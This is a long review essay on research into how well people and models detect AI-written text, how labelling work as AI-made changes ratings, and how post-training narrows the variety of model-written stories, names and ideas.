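Readers often do little better than chance at telling generated text from human writing. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) summarises several such results, including six experiments in which 4,600 people judged self-presentations with 50–52% accuracy, and one in which people judging poetry scored 46.6%. Training people to recognise text from GPT-3, an older model, raised their accuracy only to about 55%.

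Many such studies use short texts, which give readers fewer clues. If clues are spread evenly through a text and are independent of each other, d′ grows with the square root of the text's length. The Czech readers with feedback had a d′ of about 0.55 on 100 words, which would rise to about 1.5 on a 730-word article, still only about half the experts' d′.

*Can Humans Tell?* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026) concludes that people can't distinguish machine-written news from human-written news, but its evidence is weaker than the number of participants, 1,054, suggests. They rated news fragments on a scale from machine to human, and the average ratings for the two sources hardly differed. However, about 98% of the fragments were machine-written. If readers saw them in that proportion, only about 46 of the 2,318 ratings concerned human text, too few to exclude a moderate difference. A reader's accuracy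 would then mostly have measured willingness to answer "machine". The figures are also inconsistent, since 1,054 people who each judged at least five fragments would have produced more than 5,000 ratings.

### Other languages, fiction and newer models

Experienced readers are also good at telling human from generated text in some other languages. In *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?*, Wang, Xing and colleagues (2025) tested 19 native speakers who worked with language models, using 16 collections of texts in nine languages. Average accuracy was 87.6%, and readers were almost perfect on Chinese answers to everyday questions, Russian news and English peer reviews. They noticed that human writers gave exact names, dates and numbers and drew on local culture and religion, while the generated texts were generic.

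In most of these tests, readers chose between a human text and a machine text, which is easier than judging one alone. On the usual assumptions, 88% accuracy with pairs corresponds to about 79% with single texts. For most of the collections, one person did all the judging. Accuracy fell to about 50% on Vietnamese Wikipedia pages and on Arabic tweets, which one reader judged one at a time. That reader judged 85% of GPT-4o's tweets in Levantine Arabic to be human, but only 69% of the real ones.

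There is less evidence on fiction. In a pilot by Russell and colleagues, the inexperienced readers identified 63% of generated stories and the experienced reader identified 97%. But the human stories came from Reddit, where people typed in capitals and shortened "you" to "u", so the comparison hardly tested literary judgement. *StoryScope* (2026) reports that software can separate human from machine fiction by narrative choices alone, but readers may not notice those choices. Readers who recognise machine prose also do not necessarily like it less. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025) examines this question with both trained and general readers.

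The main experiment tested only five experts on polished American journalism, and developers have since replaced the models it used. For the first three batches, the researchers set the temperature to zero, which may have made the stock phrases more frequent. The o1-pro articles came from the ordinary ChatGPT interface, so the finding does not depend entirely on that setting.

Language models can still identify text written by the models of 2026. In *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026), Google's Gemini 4 Carbon detected 97% of fully machine-written documents and misclassified only one of 9,687 human documents. Claude Opus 5.5 named the right company for 98% of texts by models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The experiments did not test whether people can do the same.

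Some of the cues have changed. According to the detectors' explanations, GPT models now often use aphorisms and careful hedging, Claude writes with dry wit and ends its stories quietly, and Gemini uses many adjectives. A reader who learned in 2024 to look for "testament" and a cheerful conclusion would miss much of this, though Gemini still gives its invented people the same few common names.

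## Experiments that change only what people are told about the origin

A reader who recognises a generated story and dislikes it may be reacting to the sentences or to the knowledge that a machine wrote them. Experimenters can separate the two by giving everyone the same work to rate and changing only the statement about who made it. They assign the statements at random, so any difference in ratings beyond chance variation comes from beliefs about the origin.

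Experiments that use only correct labels can't separate the effect of the label from the effect of the writing. Suppose readers give a human story 5.0 points and a generated one 4.3 when each carries its true label. If the generated story scores 4.6 under a false human byline, the label accounts for 0.3 points of the gap and the writing for the other 0.4. Many label experiments use only generated texts, so they measure only the label's effect. The size of that effect doesn't show how good the machine writing is.

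*Beauty Is Human* (2026) calls such experiments clean for this reason, but notes that they don't show how people decide who made a work when nobody tells them. Without a label, people may like a work first and then decide that a human made it. According to the paper's subtitle, people who love a generated picture think a human made it. Similarly, readers of machine-written poems credited their favourites to human poets.

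### Poems and stories

Telling readers that AI produced a piece of creative writing lowered their ratings by an average of 6.2% across 16 experiments between March 2023 and June 2024, according to Michigan Ross' *Readers Less Favorable Toward AI-Generated Creative Writing, Berg Research Finds*. A 2023 preprint by Raj, Berg and Seamans, *Art-ificial Intelligence*, had reported that disclosure lowered ratings of emotional poems but not of short stories, which suggested that the label matters only for work that seems personal. Raj withdrew the preprint in 2024, and the team's full study, with 27,491 participants, found a penalty for stories too.

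The label has a small effect. In one of the experiments, 1,342 people read poems by ChatGPT, and what they were told about the author accounted for less than 1% of the variation in their ratings. A randomly chosen reader who thought a poet had written the poem would rate its creativity higher than a randomly chosen reader from the other group only about 55% of the time.

*People consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence* (Dolan, 2026) describes repeated attempts to remove the penalty. The researchers changed stories from the third person to the first, replaced human characters with aliens, asked readers to judge coherence instead of artistry, and had them read articles about the emotional abilities of machines. None of these changes reliably removed the penalty, although single experiments produced apparent exceptions. Giving the AI a name, a gender and a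 picture made the penalty larger in one experiment but not in two repeats. The early contrast between poems and stories may have been the same kind of fluctuation.

In the last experiment, 1,572 people read prize-winning stories by human writers. They rated a story's appeal 0.393 points lower when told that an AI model wrote it, and 0.390 points lower when told that a person wrote it using one. The stories won their prizes between 2018 and 2022 and were presumably written without AI, so traits of AI writing can't explain the drop.

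### Small effects and null results

*Know Your Author* (Todasco and Cesare, 2026) seems to contradict this. The study credited two stories of about 200 words, both written by Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, to an American writer called J. Taylor, to Claude, or to nobody. The table gives the average ratings from 254 readers and their estimates of how long the author had spent on the story.

| Author line | Rating, from 1 to 7 | Estimated writing time |
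|---|---|---|
| J. Taylor | 4.72 | 148 minutes |
| None | 4.37 | 75 minutes |
| Claude | 4.52 | 6 minutes |

None of the differences in rating was statistically significant. But the gap between Taylor and Claude was about 4%, with a margin of error of roughly 9% either way, so the result is compatible with no penalty or with one twice as large as Raj's team found. Reliably detecting a gap this small would take about 800 readers per label, and this experiment had about 80. Todasco and Cesare conclude only that any penalty is probably small.

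The label cut readers' estimates of how long the story took to write from two and a half hours to six minutes. Readers who gave longer estimates also enjoyed the story more, but perhaps people who enjoyed it guessed that it had taken longer. If believing that a story took little work made people enjoy it much less, such a large drop in the estimates should have lowered the ratings more than it did.

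Readers give up nothing by rating a story low, so the economist Martin Abel also measured behaviour. In his experiment with 654 people, the AI label lowered assessments of a short story but did not change how long people spent reading it, or how much money or work they would give to finish it. This held even for the 36% who said they valued human writing over AI writing. Similarly, in one experiment by Raj's team, the label did not change readers' willingness to give up a ten-cent bonus for another sample. Part of the penalty may therefore be an opinion about AI that people express in a rating but don't act on. Readers may also want to know how a story ends regardless of who wrote it.

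### Pictures and music

*Bias against artificial intelligence in visual art*, by Alwin de Rooij, pools the results of earlier experiments. Believing that a picture was made by AI had a moderate negative effect on judgements of its meaning, which include profundity, creativity and skill. The effects on emotion and liking, and on the perception of basic features such as colour, were small. By the usual convention, a small effect is about 0.2 standard deviations and a moderate one about 0.5. The finding on basic features rests on only six studies, while the other two rest on more than 25 each.

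Dolan (2026) reports in *Bias against AI art is so deep it changes how viewers perceive* that De Rooij was surprised by how much the bias varies. It is stronger among older people, and stronger online than in laboratories and galleries, and in some settings it nearly disappears. Many of the experiments presented the AI as an independent artist. De Rooij objects that artists normally use AI as a material, and that the idea of an artificial artist may provoke fears of replacement that have little to do with the picture.

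There is less evidence on music. Kobe Millet and colleagues ran four experiments with 1,708 people for *Defending humankind*. In the one on music, according to PsyPost's *Artworks are perceived as less creative and aesthetically valuable*, listeners felt less awe when the label said an AI had made the piece. In an experiment with paintings, the whole difference came from participants who believed that creativity belongs to humans. An average penalty can therefore combine a strong reaction in some people with none in others. Todasco and Cesare saw a similar split. Readers with a low opinion of AI were less willing to recommend the story under Claude's name, while readers who admired AI were not.

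### Eeriness without a flaw

Raj's team also asked about eeriness in some of its experiments. The label affected the answers, and eeriness accounted for part of the penalty, which implies that the same story seemed eerier when readers believed a machine had written it. The category uncertainty theory predicts the opposite, so the result fits better with Gray and Wegner's idea that machines disturb people when they seem to have feelings.

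The University of Mississippi's *Ole Miss Study Explores Why Some AI Ads Fail While Others Succeed* (2026) describes research in which Chang-Won Choi and Robert Magee give almost the same explanation for reactions to advertisements. Magee says viewers think, "Machines do not feel, but this machine is telling me that it does." The researchers warn that a generated picture of a hungry child can make people feel tricked.

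Choi and Magee think that people object less when the AI has an evident purpose. In 2023, Coca-Cola let fans make their own pictures with its logo, which would hardly have been possible without AI, and people enjoyed it. People mocked the company's 2025 Christmas commercial, which human animators could have made. This comparison illustrates the idea but is a poor test of it, because fans made something in the first campaign and only watched the second. The university gives no effect sizes for the experiments, so it is unclear how much an evident purpose helps.

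Disclosure can also make people like an advertisement more. SERVSIG, a network of researchers who study services, describes four experiments with about 1,175 people. In the first two, a clearer statement of AI's part made the production process more credible, so people liked the advertisement more. These experiments varied how clear the disclosure was, so people may still have preferred an advertisement made without AI.

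### Writers who had preferred the machine's prose

In label experiments, people are told whether a person or a machine made something before they judge it. Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026), in *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, interviewed 21 writers who found out only after judging. Nearly all were students or graduates of leading American writing programmes, and they had taken part in a blind comparison of human and machine excerpts. Before the interview, each writer received ten pairs in which a judge had preferred the machine's excerpt to the writer's own, and five in which the writer had preferred the machine's excerpt to a colleague's.

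Many were upset. One was "pretty horrified", and another said, "you want to always be picking the person". Several then said that the value of writing came from its process and intention instead of the qualities they had praised. One described writing as "a way of seeing or a way of thinking" that AI eliminates. Another said that people buy a book expecting "another mind at work on the other side".

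Not everyone responded this way. One writer worried about having chosen the more readable excerpt over the more original one, which is a doubt about taste rather than origin. Another accepted the judgement and changed their opinion of AI, calling it "a competent writer who is sometimes kind of funny".

Critics could call the writers' shift to valuing process a rationalisation, since it protects their profession just when the machine's writing has been judged better. But people can also discover what they value by learning something new, as someone might on finding out that a friend had paid a stranger to write a moving letter of condolence. The interviews can't distinguish these explanations, partly because the researchers had selected only pairs in which the machine's text had won. It would help to ask writers how much process matters before they read anything.

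### Two cancelled novels

In March 2026, the publisher Hachette cancelled the American edition of *Shy Girl*, a horror novel by Mia Ballard, a day after the *New York Times* presented evidence that AI had generated it. Ballard denied using AI personally and said that an acquaintance she had hired did so, according to Briefly's *Hachette pulls horror novel Shy Girl after suspected AI use*. She had self-published the book in February 2025, and Hachette's British arm had released it that autumn. Early reviews were positive, and thousands of people rated it on Goodreads, The Washington Times (2026) reports.

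Hachette changed its mind because of the text's origin, since it had already been willing to publish the words. But the case doesn't isolate the effect of origin as well as an experiment would. Readers had complained for months about the prose and a lack of depth, according to Publishers Weekly's *While AI Discourse Rages, Publishing Has More Questions Than Answers* (2026). Some of them may have disliked the writing before they became suspicious of its origin.

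A second case separates the two a little better, because the signs of AI were found in file metadata and the novel had been good enough to win a prize. *Canadian publisher Boréal cuts ties with author* (Entangled Text, 2026) reports that Boréal dropped the novelist, Thélyson Orélien, after an outside analysis of certain files. Boréal could not establish how Orélien had used AI, if at all. *Rowohlt drops Orélien's novel* (Entangled Text, 2026) reports that the German publisher Rowohlt then cancelled its translation, saying that undisclosed use of AI undermines authorship. Entangled Text sells AI writing software, so it has an interest in such disputes.

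Publishers also have to protect their reputations and be able to trust their authors, so their decisions don't show how much readers care about the use of AI. Those decisions do give authors a reason to hide it. The novelist Coral Hart, who claims to have written 370 novels with AI since 2025, advises others not to disclose their use of it.

### Originals and duplicates

People cared about the origin of art long before generative AI. In *Art and Authenticity* (2012), the psychologists George Newman and Paul Bloom asked why an original painting is worth more than a perfect duplicate. In five experiments, they described imaginary cases of duplication and varied the kind of object and how the original and the copy came about.

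Newman and Bloom's results supported two explanations. The first, which they call performance, is that people value an artwork as the product of a unique creative act, which a copyist does not repeat. The second, which they call contagion, is that people value the artist's physical contact with the work, as if something of the artist had rubbed off on the canvas.

Contagion hardly applies to a printed novel, since the author never touched the reader's copy. The idea of a performance does apply, and it may explain why adjusting for how authentic a story seemed removed the penalty whenever Raj's team measured authenticity. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because readers rated authenticity after seeing the label, and a reader who has come to dislike a story may rate it lower on every scale. A generated story also doesn't have to copy a particular work, so experiments with duplicates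 can't show how much value it should lose.

### Prejudice or a reasonable concern

Labels may change ratings because prejudice makes people misjudge the work, or because people reasonably care who made it and include this in their rating. One way to test these explanations is to look at which judgements the label changes. The maker of a painting is relevant to the skill and feeling behind it, but not to the brightness of its colours.

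De Rooij's results support both readings. The largest effect was on judgements of meaning and skill, where origin is relevant, but origin also had a small effect on how people perceived colour. The results in Haverals (2025), *The human-authorship halo*, are harder to explain as a reasonable concern about origin. In its experiments, 556 people and 13 AI models judged passages by the French writer Raymond Queneau and versions by GPT-4, which were labelled correctly, incorrectly or not at all. Judges counted the same feature for or against a passage depending on who they were told had written it. The bias was stronger in the models, which Haverals suggests learned it from human culture during training.

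Scientific American's *People who know more about AI art find it less ethical* reports that people who understand AI better object more, which suggests that the prejudice doesn't come from ignorance. But the finding is about ethics. People may be objecting to the use of artists' work without consent, and someone can hold this view and still find the picture beautiful.

Magee expects people to get used to AI as they got used to computer-generated effects in films, and de Rooij compares the reaction to early anxieties about photography. But even if the penalty does fade, that wouldn't show it was a prejudice, because people may have stopped caring about something that was worth caring about.

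People do seem to care about origin, since they also care about it when no machine is involved. But this does not easily explain why Raj's team found the same penalty for a person using AI as for AI alone. Readers who care about the human behind a story should object less when there is one. Perhaps they assumed that the person had only typed a request. An experiment could test this by telling some readers that the person chose the plot and rewrote every sentence, and others that the person wrote only one line of instructions. If readers care how much the person contributed, the first group should rate the same story higher.

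## Measurements of thousands of outputs at once

A reader of one story cannot tell how many others resemble it. Researchers can find out by collecting thousands of outputs and using software to compare them. The results depend heavily on what the software counts and what the researchers compare the outputs with.

### How to measure similarity

Suppose a reader gives each of ten stories 8 out of 10, which is enough to pass a quality check. Six of the main characters are named Elara, two are named Elias, and the other two each have a name no other character has. The main characters share a name in 16 of the 45 possible pairs of stories, so two stories picked at random have a 36% chance of sharing one. This chance is called the collision probability, and it would be zero if all ten names were different.

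Another measure is the effective number of distinct answers. If pᵢ is the share of stories that use name i, then

effective number = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

For the editor's ten stories, this comes to about 3.0. The stories use four names, but they are only as varied as a set that uses three names equally often.

To use either measure, someone must decide which answers count as the same. This is easy for names but hard for plots, so many researchers use embeddings instead. Software turns each text into an embedding, a long list of numbers that can be treated as a direction in space, and texts with related content have similar directions. The cosine similarity of two texts is 1 if their directions are the same and near 0 if the texts are unrelated. Nobody has to define categories, but a similarity of 0.8 is hard to interpret because topic, format, wording and ideas all affect it.

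The simplest measure is how often each word or grammatical construction occurs in a large sample of text.

### Grammar and vocabulary

In *Do LLMs write like humans?*, Reinhart and colleagues (2025) gave language models 500 words of a human text and had them write the next 500. According to the summary in *Attribution Quality in AI-Generated Content* (2025), they measured 66 features of grammar, rhetoric and word choice. Models with instruction training used present participial clauses ("smiling at the crowd") two to five times as often as people did, and nouns made from verbs or adjectives, such as "development", 1.5 to 2 times as often. GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini used "camaraderie" and "palpable" at more than 100 times the human rate.

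Even a hundredfold difference in how often a word is used can be impossible to notice in a single text. If people use a word once in a million words, a model that uses it 100 times as often will include it in only about one of every 20 passages of 500 words.

People's prose also varies from page to page, so *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) measures each model's departure from human style relative to the usual difference between two consecutive passages of human text. The gap seems to depend on genre too. In *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026), a statistical model used linguistic features to distinguish human from machine-written scientific prose. Given one text of each kind, it would rank them correctly about 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

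### Narrative choices in 61,608 stories

A developer could train a model to avoid the word "palpable" without changing the stories it tells. *StoryScope*, whose authors include two of the researchers who tested the five expert readers, therefore examined what happens in stories as well as their wording.

The researchers took 10,272 short stories from Books3, a collection of published books. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote a prompt describing each story's premise. Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5 then each wrote a story from every prompt, apart from a few refusals. Together with the originals, this made 61,608 stories, averaging about 4,750 words.

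To decide what to measure, the researchers set aside 100 prompts and had GPT-5.1 outline the plot, characters, setting and so on of all six stories for each prompt. GPT-5.1 compared the outlines and proposed multiple-choice questions whose answers differed between sources. After the researchers merged near-duplicates, 304 questions remained, such as how often the story jumps in time. Gemini 3 Flash answered all 304 for every story. The researchers then trained a program on most of the answers to separate human stories from machine ones, and tested it on stories from prompts not used in training.

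Without the 47 questions about style, the program reached a macro-F1 of 93.2%. The F1 score for a group combines the share of its stories that the program labels correctly with the share of the program's labels for that group that are correct. Macro-F1 averages the scores for human and machine stories, so both groups count equally even though there are five times as many machine stories. A program that always answered "machine" would be right 83% of the time but have a macro-F1 of about 45%.

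| Narrative choice | Machine stories | Human stories |
|---|---|---|
| The narrator states the theme | 77% | 52% |
| There are no subplots | 79% | 57% |
| The protagonist's choices bring about the resolution | 69% | 46% |
| Bodily sensations convey emotion | 81% | 38% |
| The text names emotions outright | 8% | 29% |
| The text refers to specific works or authors | 24% | 47% |
| The narrator addresses the reader | 7% | 28% |

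Any one of these choices is only weak evidence of whether a person or a machine wrote a particular story. If a reader thought the two equally likely, finding a stated theme should raise the probability of a machine only to 60%. The program does well because it combines hundreds of such clues, which few readers would try to do.

The researchers also had Gemini rewrite 278 of its own stories to remove clichés, purple prose and similar faults. The program's score on these stories fell from 95.5% to 93.9%, so the rewriting made them slightly harder to recognise. Programs that analysed the text itself did better, scoring up to 99.9%. They are therefore a better way to detect machine fiction, but narrative choices help explain how it differs from human fiction.

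### What else could separate the stories

Editors had chosen the human stories for publication, often after revision, while the models' stories went into the collection as generated. Some of the difference may therefore come from selection and editing rather than from whether a human or a model wrote the story. A comparison with amateurs' first drafts could give quite different results.

The prompts are a more serious problem. A human author could invent a subplot or a flashback, but the models received only what Gemini had extracted as the premise. If Gemini left out the subplots, a person who wrote from the same prompt might leave them out too. Giving some of these prompts to human writers would test this. The prompts probably had less effect on how the stories convey emotion, because a premise seldom specifies whether to say that a character "felt afraid" or to describe a tightening chest.

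The score was still 93.2% when the researchers compared stories of similar length. That comparison matters because stories by Gemini, DeepSeek and Kimi averaged about 3,000 words, roughly half the human length, which leaves less room for subplots.

A model, Gemini, also answered the questions. Two people checked 240 of its answers, covering 12 stories. One agreed with 92% of them and the other with 80%, and the two agreed with each other on 77%. Gemini therefore seems about as consistent as a human judge, but 12 stories are too few to rule out a subtler bias. If Gemini is more likely to find a stated theme in prose that sounds machine-made, style still affects answers that were supposed to be independent of it.

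These confounds cast more doubt on the size of particular differences than on the finding that the two groups differ. They also affect the claims about variety. Human stories were 22% further from their own average than a typical model's stories were from theirs. This compares thousands of authors with one model, which is fair for readers who would otherwise have read thousands of authors. The finding that human stories are "rarer" is weaker, because the researchers measured rarity by a story's distance from its 25 nearest neighbours. There were five machine stories for each human one, so machine stories may have closer neighbours simply because there are more of them.

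### Elara, Elias and Leo

Names avoid most of these difficulties because checking whether two characters are both called Elara doesn't require a model's judgement. Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026), in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, collected 44,782 stories in English, Spanish, French and German. They count 20 models, though several are versions of the same model that also accept images or reason at length before answering. Each story generally had to include five given pictograms in order.

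When the models named characters freely, each gave its most common name to more than a fifth of the characters it named, on average. The average collision probability, the chance that two of a model's characters share a name, was 7.3%, about what it would be if a model used only 14 names equally often. Elias (the lighthouse keeper in the nebula story), Elara and Leo were among the five most common names in all four languages.

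The names' popularity in real life doesn't explain this. In French, Leo is popular with parents, but it made up 16.6% of the generated characters and only 0.7% of births. In the other three languages, none of the five most common generated names was among the five most common in official records. Novelists don't choose names in proportion to births either, so a better comparison would have been stories that people wrote from the same pictograms.

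The researchers also told each model not to use the 20 names it had used most. Those names almost disappeared, but the models began to overuse others. Google's Gemma 3 27B, for example, named 44 characters Hemlock. In English, the share of characters with a name found in US records fell from 52% to 20%, because the models began inventing names. The stories still repeated one another, but a reader who had learned to look for Elara would not suspect them.

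Collisions fell to 0.4% when software kept a running count of the names already used and chose among several candidates for each new story. This worked because the software had information about the whole set, which a model answering a single request normally lacks. But it changed only the names, so the plots may have been as similar as before.

### Similarity between models

*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) suggests that switching to another company's model may not help much if a reader is tired of one model's stories. The researchers took 100 open-ended requests from real chatbot conversations and collected 50 answers to each from 25 models. In 79% of cases, a model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. The averages for answers from two different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both advertised a phone case with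 the words "Elevate your iPhone with our", and two of Alibaba's Qwen models gave exactly the same motto for a self-help page.

As a baseline, Jiang and colleagues give the similarity of answers to unrelated requests, 0.1 to 0.2. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that any two sensible answers to the same request would score higher. Using the original answers, they measured the similarity of pairs that respond to the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. The typical similarity was already 0.70 to 0.72, and 20–32% of these pairs scored above 0.8. In the original study, 61% of all pairs scored above 0.8, even with a sampling method meant to increase variety. So a good part of the high scores comes from answering the same request, but there is real repetition as well.

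Counting ideas gives a clearer picture than similarity scores. Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 newer models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, and 80.5% of the 750 answers mentioned a river. Among the answers that offered a single metaphor, the effective number of metaphors was 1.86. But answers about time were among the least varied of the 12 topics they tried, and people have compared time to a river since Heraclitus, so human writers might repeat one another almost as much. Schaeffer and colleagues began collecting human answers to find out, but suspected that a language model had written most of the ones they received.

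Models do differ from one another. Jiang and colleagues found that the 50 most similar answers to a request came from about eight models on average, compared with about 22 if it made no difference which model wrote an answer. In *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (2026), each of six models' reviews formed a separate cluster. *StoryScope*'s program could also identify which of six sources wrote a story 68% of the time from narrative choices alone, compared with 17% for guessing. GPT-5.4 tended to use gossip in its plots, for instance, while events in Claude's stories escalated less. But even the two most different models were closer to each other, on average, than any model was to the human authors. Changing models may therefore give a reader stories told in a different manner, but not a much wider range of stories.

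### People who write with models

People also ask models for help with their own writing, which can make work by different authors more similar. Much of the later research builds on an experiment by Doshi and Hauser (2024) in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*. They had 293 people each write an eight-sentence story for teenagers and young adults. One group wrote alone, another could ask GPT-4 for a three-sentence idea, and a third could ask for up to five ideas. Another 600 people then rated the stories without knowing who had been offered help.

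Novelty ratings were 5.4% higher than for unaided stories in the group with one idea and 8.1% higher in the group with up to five. Writers who had done poorly on a separate creativity test gained the most, and those who had done well gained almost nothing. But the stories in both assisted groups were more like one another than the unaided stories were. Each writer had a reason to accept help that made the collection as a whole less varied.

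The loss of variety was small. Similarity rose by 0.87 points out of 100 with one idea and by 0.72 with up to five. Doshi and Hauser report that the 0.87-point rise equals 10.7% of the range of similarity scores among unaided stories. Wan and Kalman (2025), in *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation*, describe it as a 10.7% rise in similarity, which makes the effect sound much larger.

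Wan and Kalman more convincingly point out that, in the original design, writers given the same topic all received ideas from an identical prompt. They had GPT-4o invent plots in the manner of ten fictional people, including Carlos, a comedy lover from the Caribbean. Stories by writers who saw these plots were as varied as stories by people who wrote alone. At least some of the original loss of variety therefore came from giving writers ideas from the same prompt.

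People ordinarily can also argue with a model, edit its text or ignore it. *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (Jo and Raghavan, 2026) reports two randomised experiments that allowed all of this, in which 200 people wrote short stories and 400 wrote advertisements for a camera. The model's first full drafts were very similar, and many of the stories opened with "I woke up". People changed the drafts a great deal, and the drafts were on average 43% more similar to one another than the finished texts were. Even so, the finished texts were significantly more alike than texts written without the model in 19 of 28 comparisons of embeddings. In the short stories, people restored most of the variety in wording but less of the variety in narrative and style.

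Half the participants could earn a bonus for originality and the other half for technical quality. Among people who wrote advertisements with AI, those offered the originality bonus produced more varied work on six of seven measures. The short stories showed no reliable difference. People who copied little of the model's text generally wrote stories as varied as those of people without AI, but they had chosen how much to copy, so they may have been the people with the clearest ideas of their own.

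The same doubt applies to part of *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026). The researchers asked 100 people to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness, and gave 55 of them access to GPT-4o mini. The essays of heavy users formed a tight cluster, while those of light users were spread out like the essays of people without access. Heavy users said their essays were less creative and less in their own voice, but they were about as satisfied with them as the people who had written alone.

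A second experiment avoids self-selection by starting from finished drafts. Abdulhai and colleagues took 86 student essays about self-driving cars from 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and had three models revise them using an expert's comments. The students had revised the same drafts, making small changes in many directions. The models made larger changes, which moved the essays in a common direction. Even when told to make minimal edits, the models cut pronouns by 31–56% and increased adjectives by 40–87%, while the students typically changed either by less than 5%. One student had written that the benefits did not outweigh the drawbacks, so "perhaps America is not ready for self-driving cars". Claude Haiku, asked to correct the grammar, dropped the "perhaps" and wrote that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits, which left a grammatical sentence whose reason contradicts its conclusion.

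AI rewriting can reduce some kinds of variety while increasing others. In *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?*, Inoshita, Omura and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5-mini rewrite 1,375 student essays with three different instructions. The variation in how the essays held together fell by 70–78%, while the range of perspectives grew. Specific instructions could make the depth of argument more varied instead of less. The students took no part in the rewriting, so the results describe what would happen if they accepted every change. Another model, GPT-5, did the scoring.

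There are signs of the same change outside experiments. *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (2025) reports that variation in the linguistic complexity of online writing fell sharply when ChatGPT appeared and fell further as its use grew. The timing is consistent with ChatGPT being the cause, but a website's users and rules can change too, so this is weaker causal evidence than the experiment in which models and students revised the same essays.

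## Where in training the narrowing appears

Comparing finished models shows how similar their stories are, but not which step of training made them similar. To find that step, researchers need checkpoints, copies of one model that the developer saved after each step. Few companies publish them. One early explanation of mode collapse, made without checkpoints, was that it came from a method that OpenAI hadn't in fact used.

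### The wrong suspect

*Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022), a forum report from the AI safety company Conjecture, described text-davinci-002, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions. When the prompt asked whether bugs are real, the output was almost always that the question has no one answer, and single tokens often had a probability above 99%. When the prompt asked for a random number from 0 to 100, 97 was much more likely than most other numbers, while the base model's answers were spread fairly evenly. The answer about bugs changed little at a temperature of 1.4, and at 1.9 the text turned into nonsense before it became usefully varied. The most likely numbers also bore little relation to the base model's, so training seemed to have done more than sharpen the original distribution.

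The report's first title gave RLHF as the cause, but OpenAI had not trained this model with RLHF. It had used supervised fine-tuning on human-written answers and on model outputs that labellers had rated 7 out of 7, according to *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*. The report's author had discussed the behaviour with dozens of people over several months, and none had corrected the mistake.

This doesn't fully rule out RLHF as a cause. Jan Leike of OpenAI said that the top-rated outputs came from "a mix of previously trained models". If some of those models had been through RLHF, fine-tuning on their outputs could have copied habits that RLHF had created. Later comparisons of OpenAI's public models conflicted. The post *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse* reported more collapse in text-davinci-002 than in models trained with RLHF, some of which gave more varied outputs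 than base models. But a commenter on that post had found text-davinci-003, which OpenAI did train with RLHF, less diverse than text-davinci-002. Nobody outside OpenAI knew how the training data for those two models differed, so neither comparison could isolate the effect of RLHF.

### Three routes from one base model

The Allen Institute for AI publishes the checkpoints and training data of its Olmo models. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) compares 13 checkpoints of the seven-billion-parameter Olmo 3, all trained from the same base model by three routes.

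The Think models reason at length before answering. Their supervised fine-tuning (SFT) used about 2.3 million examples with answers from only two teacher models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. They then went through preference tuning with DPO and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The Instruct models answer directly and went through the same three stages, but their SFT examples came from a wider range of sources, including several OpenAI models. For the RL-Zero models, the institute skipped the first two stages and applied reinforcement learning to the base model.

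Karouzos and colleagues gave every checkpoint the same requests from 15 tasks, including summaries, mathematics, programming, fiction and contested questions, and collected 16 answers to each request. They measured semantic diversity as the average distance between the answers' embeddings, and used the embeddings to calculate an effective number of distinct answers, from 1 to 16. Another language model, GPT-4.1 mini, judged each checkpoint's stories against the base model's.

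| Checkpoint | Semantic diversity, all tasks | Semantic diversity, stories | Effective number of stories | Wins against base model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 100% | 100% | 6.9 | – |
| Think, after SFT | 38% | 44% | 2.9 | 97% |
| Think, after DPO | 34% | 38% | 2.6 | 98% |
| Think, final | 38% | 37% | 2.6 | 97% |
| Instruct, after SFT | 62% | 51% | 3.2 | 93% |
| Instruct, after DPO | 39% | 42% | 2.8 | 97% |
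| Instruct, final | 34% | 37% | 2.6 | 97% |
| RL-Zero, average of six | 93% | 100% | 6.9 | 52% |

Across all tasks, SFT on the two teachers' answers removed 62% of the base model's semantic diversity, while SFT on broader data removed 38%. Preference tuning then removed a further 4% in the Think models and 23% in the Instruct models. Karouzos and colleagues infer that the training data determine the stage at which diversity is lost. Two teachers cover only a small part of the range of possible answers, so a model that imitates them narrows at once, leaving little for preference tuning to remove.

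That reading is plausible, but the 62% and 38% are harder to compare than they look. The institute started the Instruct models from the Think model after SFT, not from the base model. Training on the broader data then raised diversity from 38% to 62% of the base model's level, so it reversed part of an earlier loss rather than causing a smaller one. The Instruct examples also left out the long reasoning and added practice in calling software tools, so the number of teachers was not the only change. The shared starting point may also help explain why both routes end at nearly the same level.

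The broader data helped much less with stories, raising diversity only from 44% to 51%. SFT accounts for 88% of the total loss of diversity in the Think models' stories and 78% in the Instruct models'. It also accounts for most of the improvement in quality, since the judge already preferred the stories after SFT at least 93% of the time. However, the judge is itself a language model and may be biased toward the kind of stories these models write.

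The final models told only two or three different stories, but they varied their wording more than the base model did. On a scale from 0 to 1, variety in wording rose from 0.23 in the base model's stories to about 0.80 in those of both final models. Someone who measured only wording would have concluded that post-training made the stories more diverse. Part of the rise probably came from reduced repetition, because base models tend to repeat themselves at low temperatures and the researchers used a temperature of 0.6.

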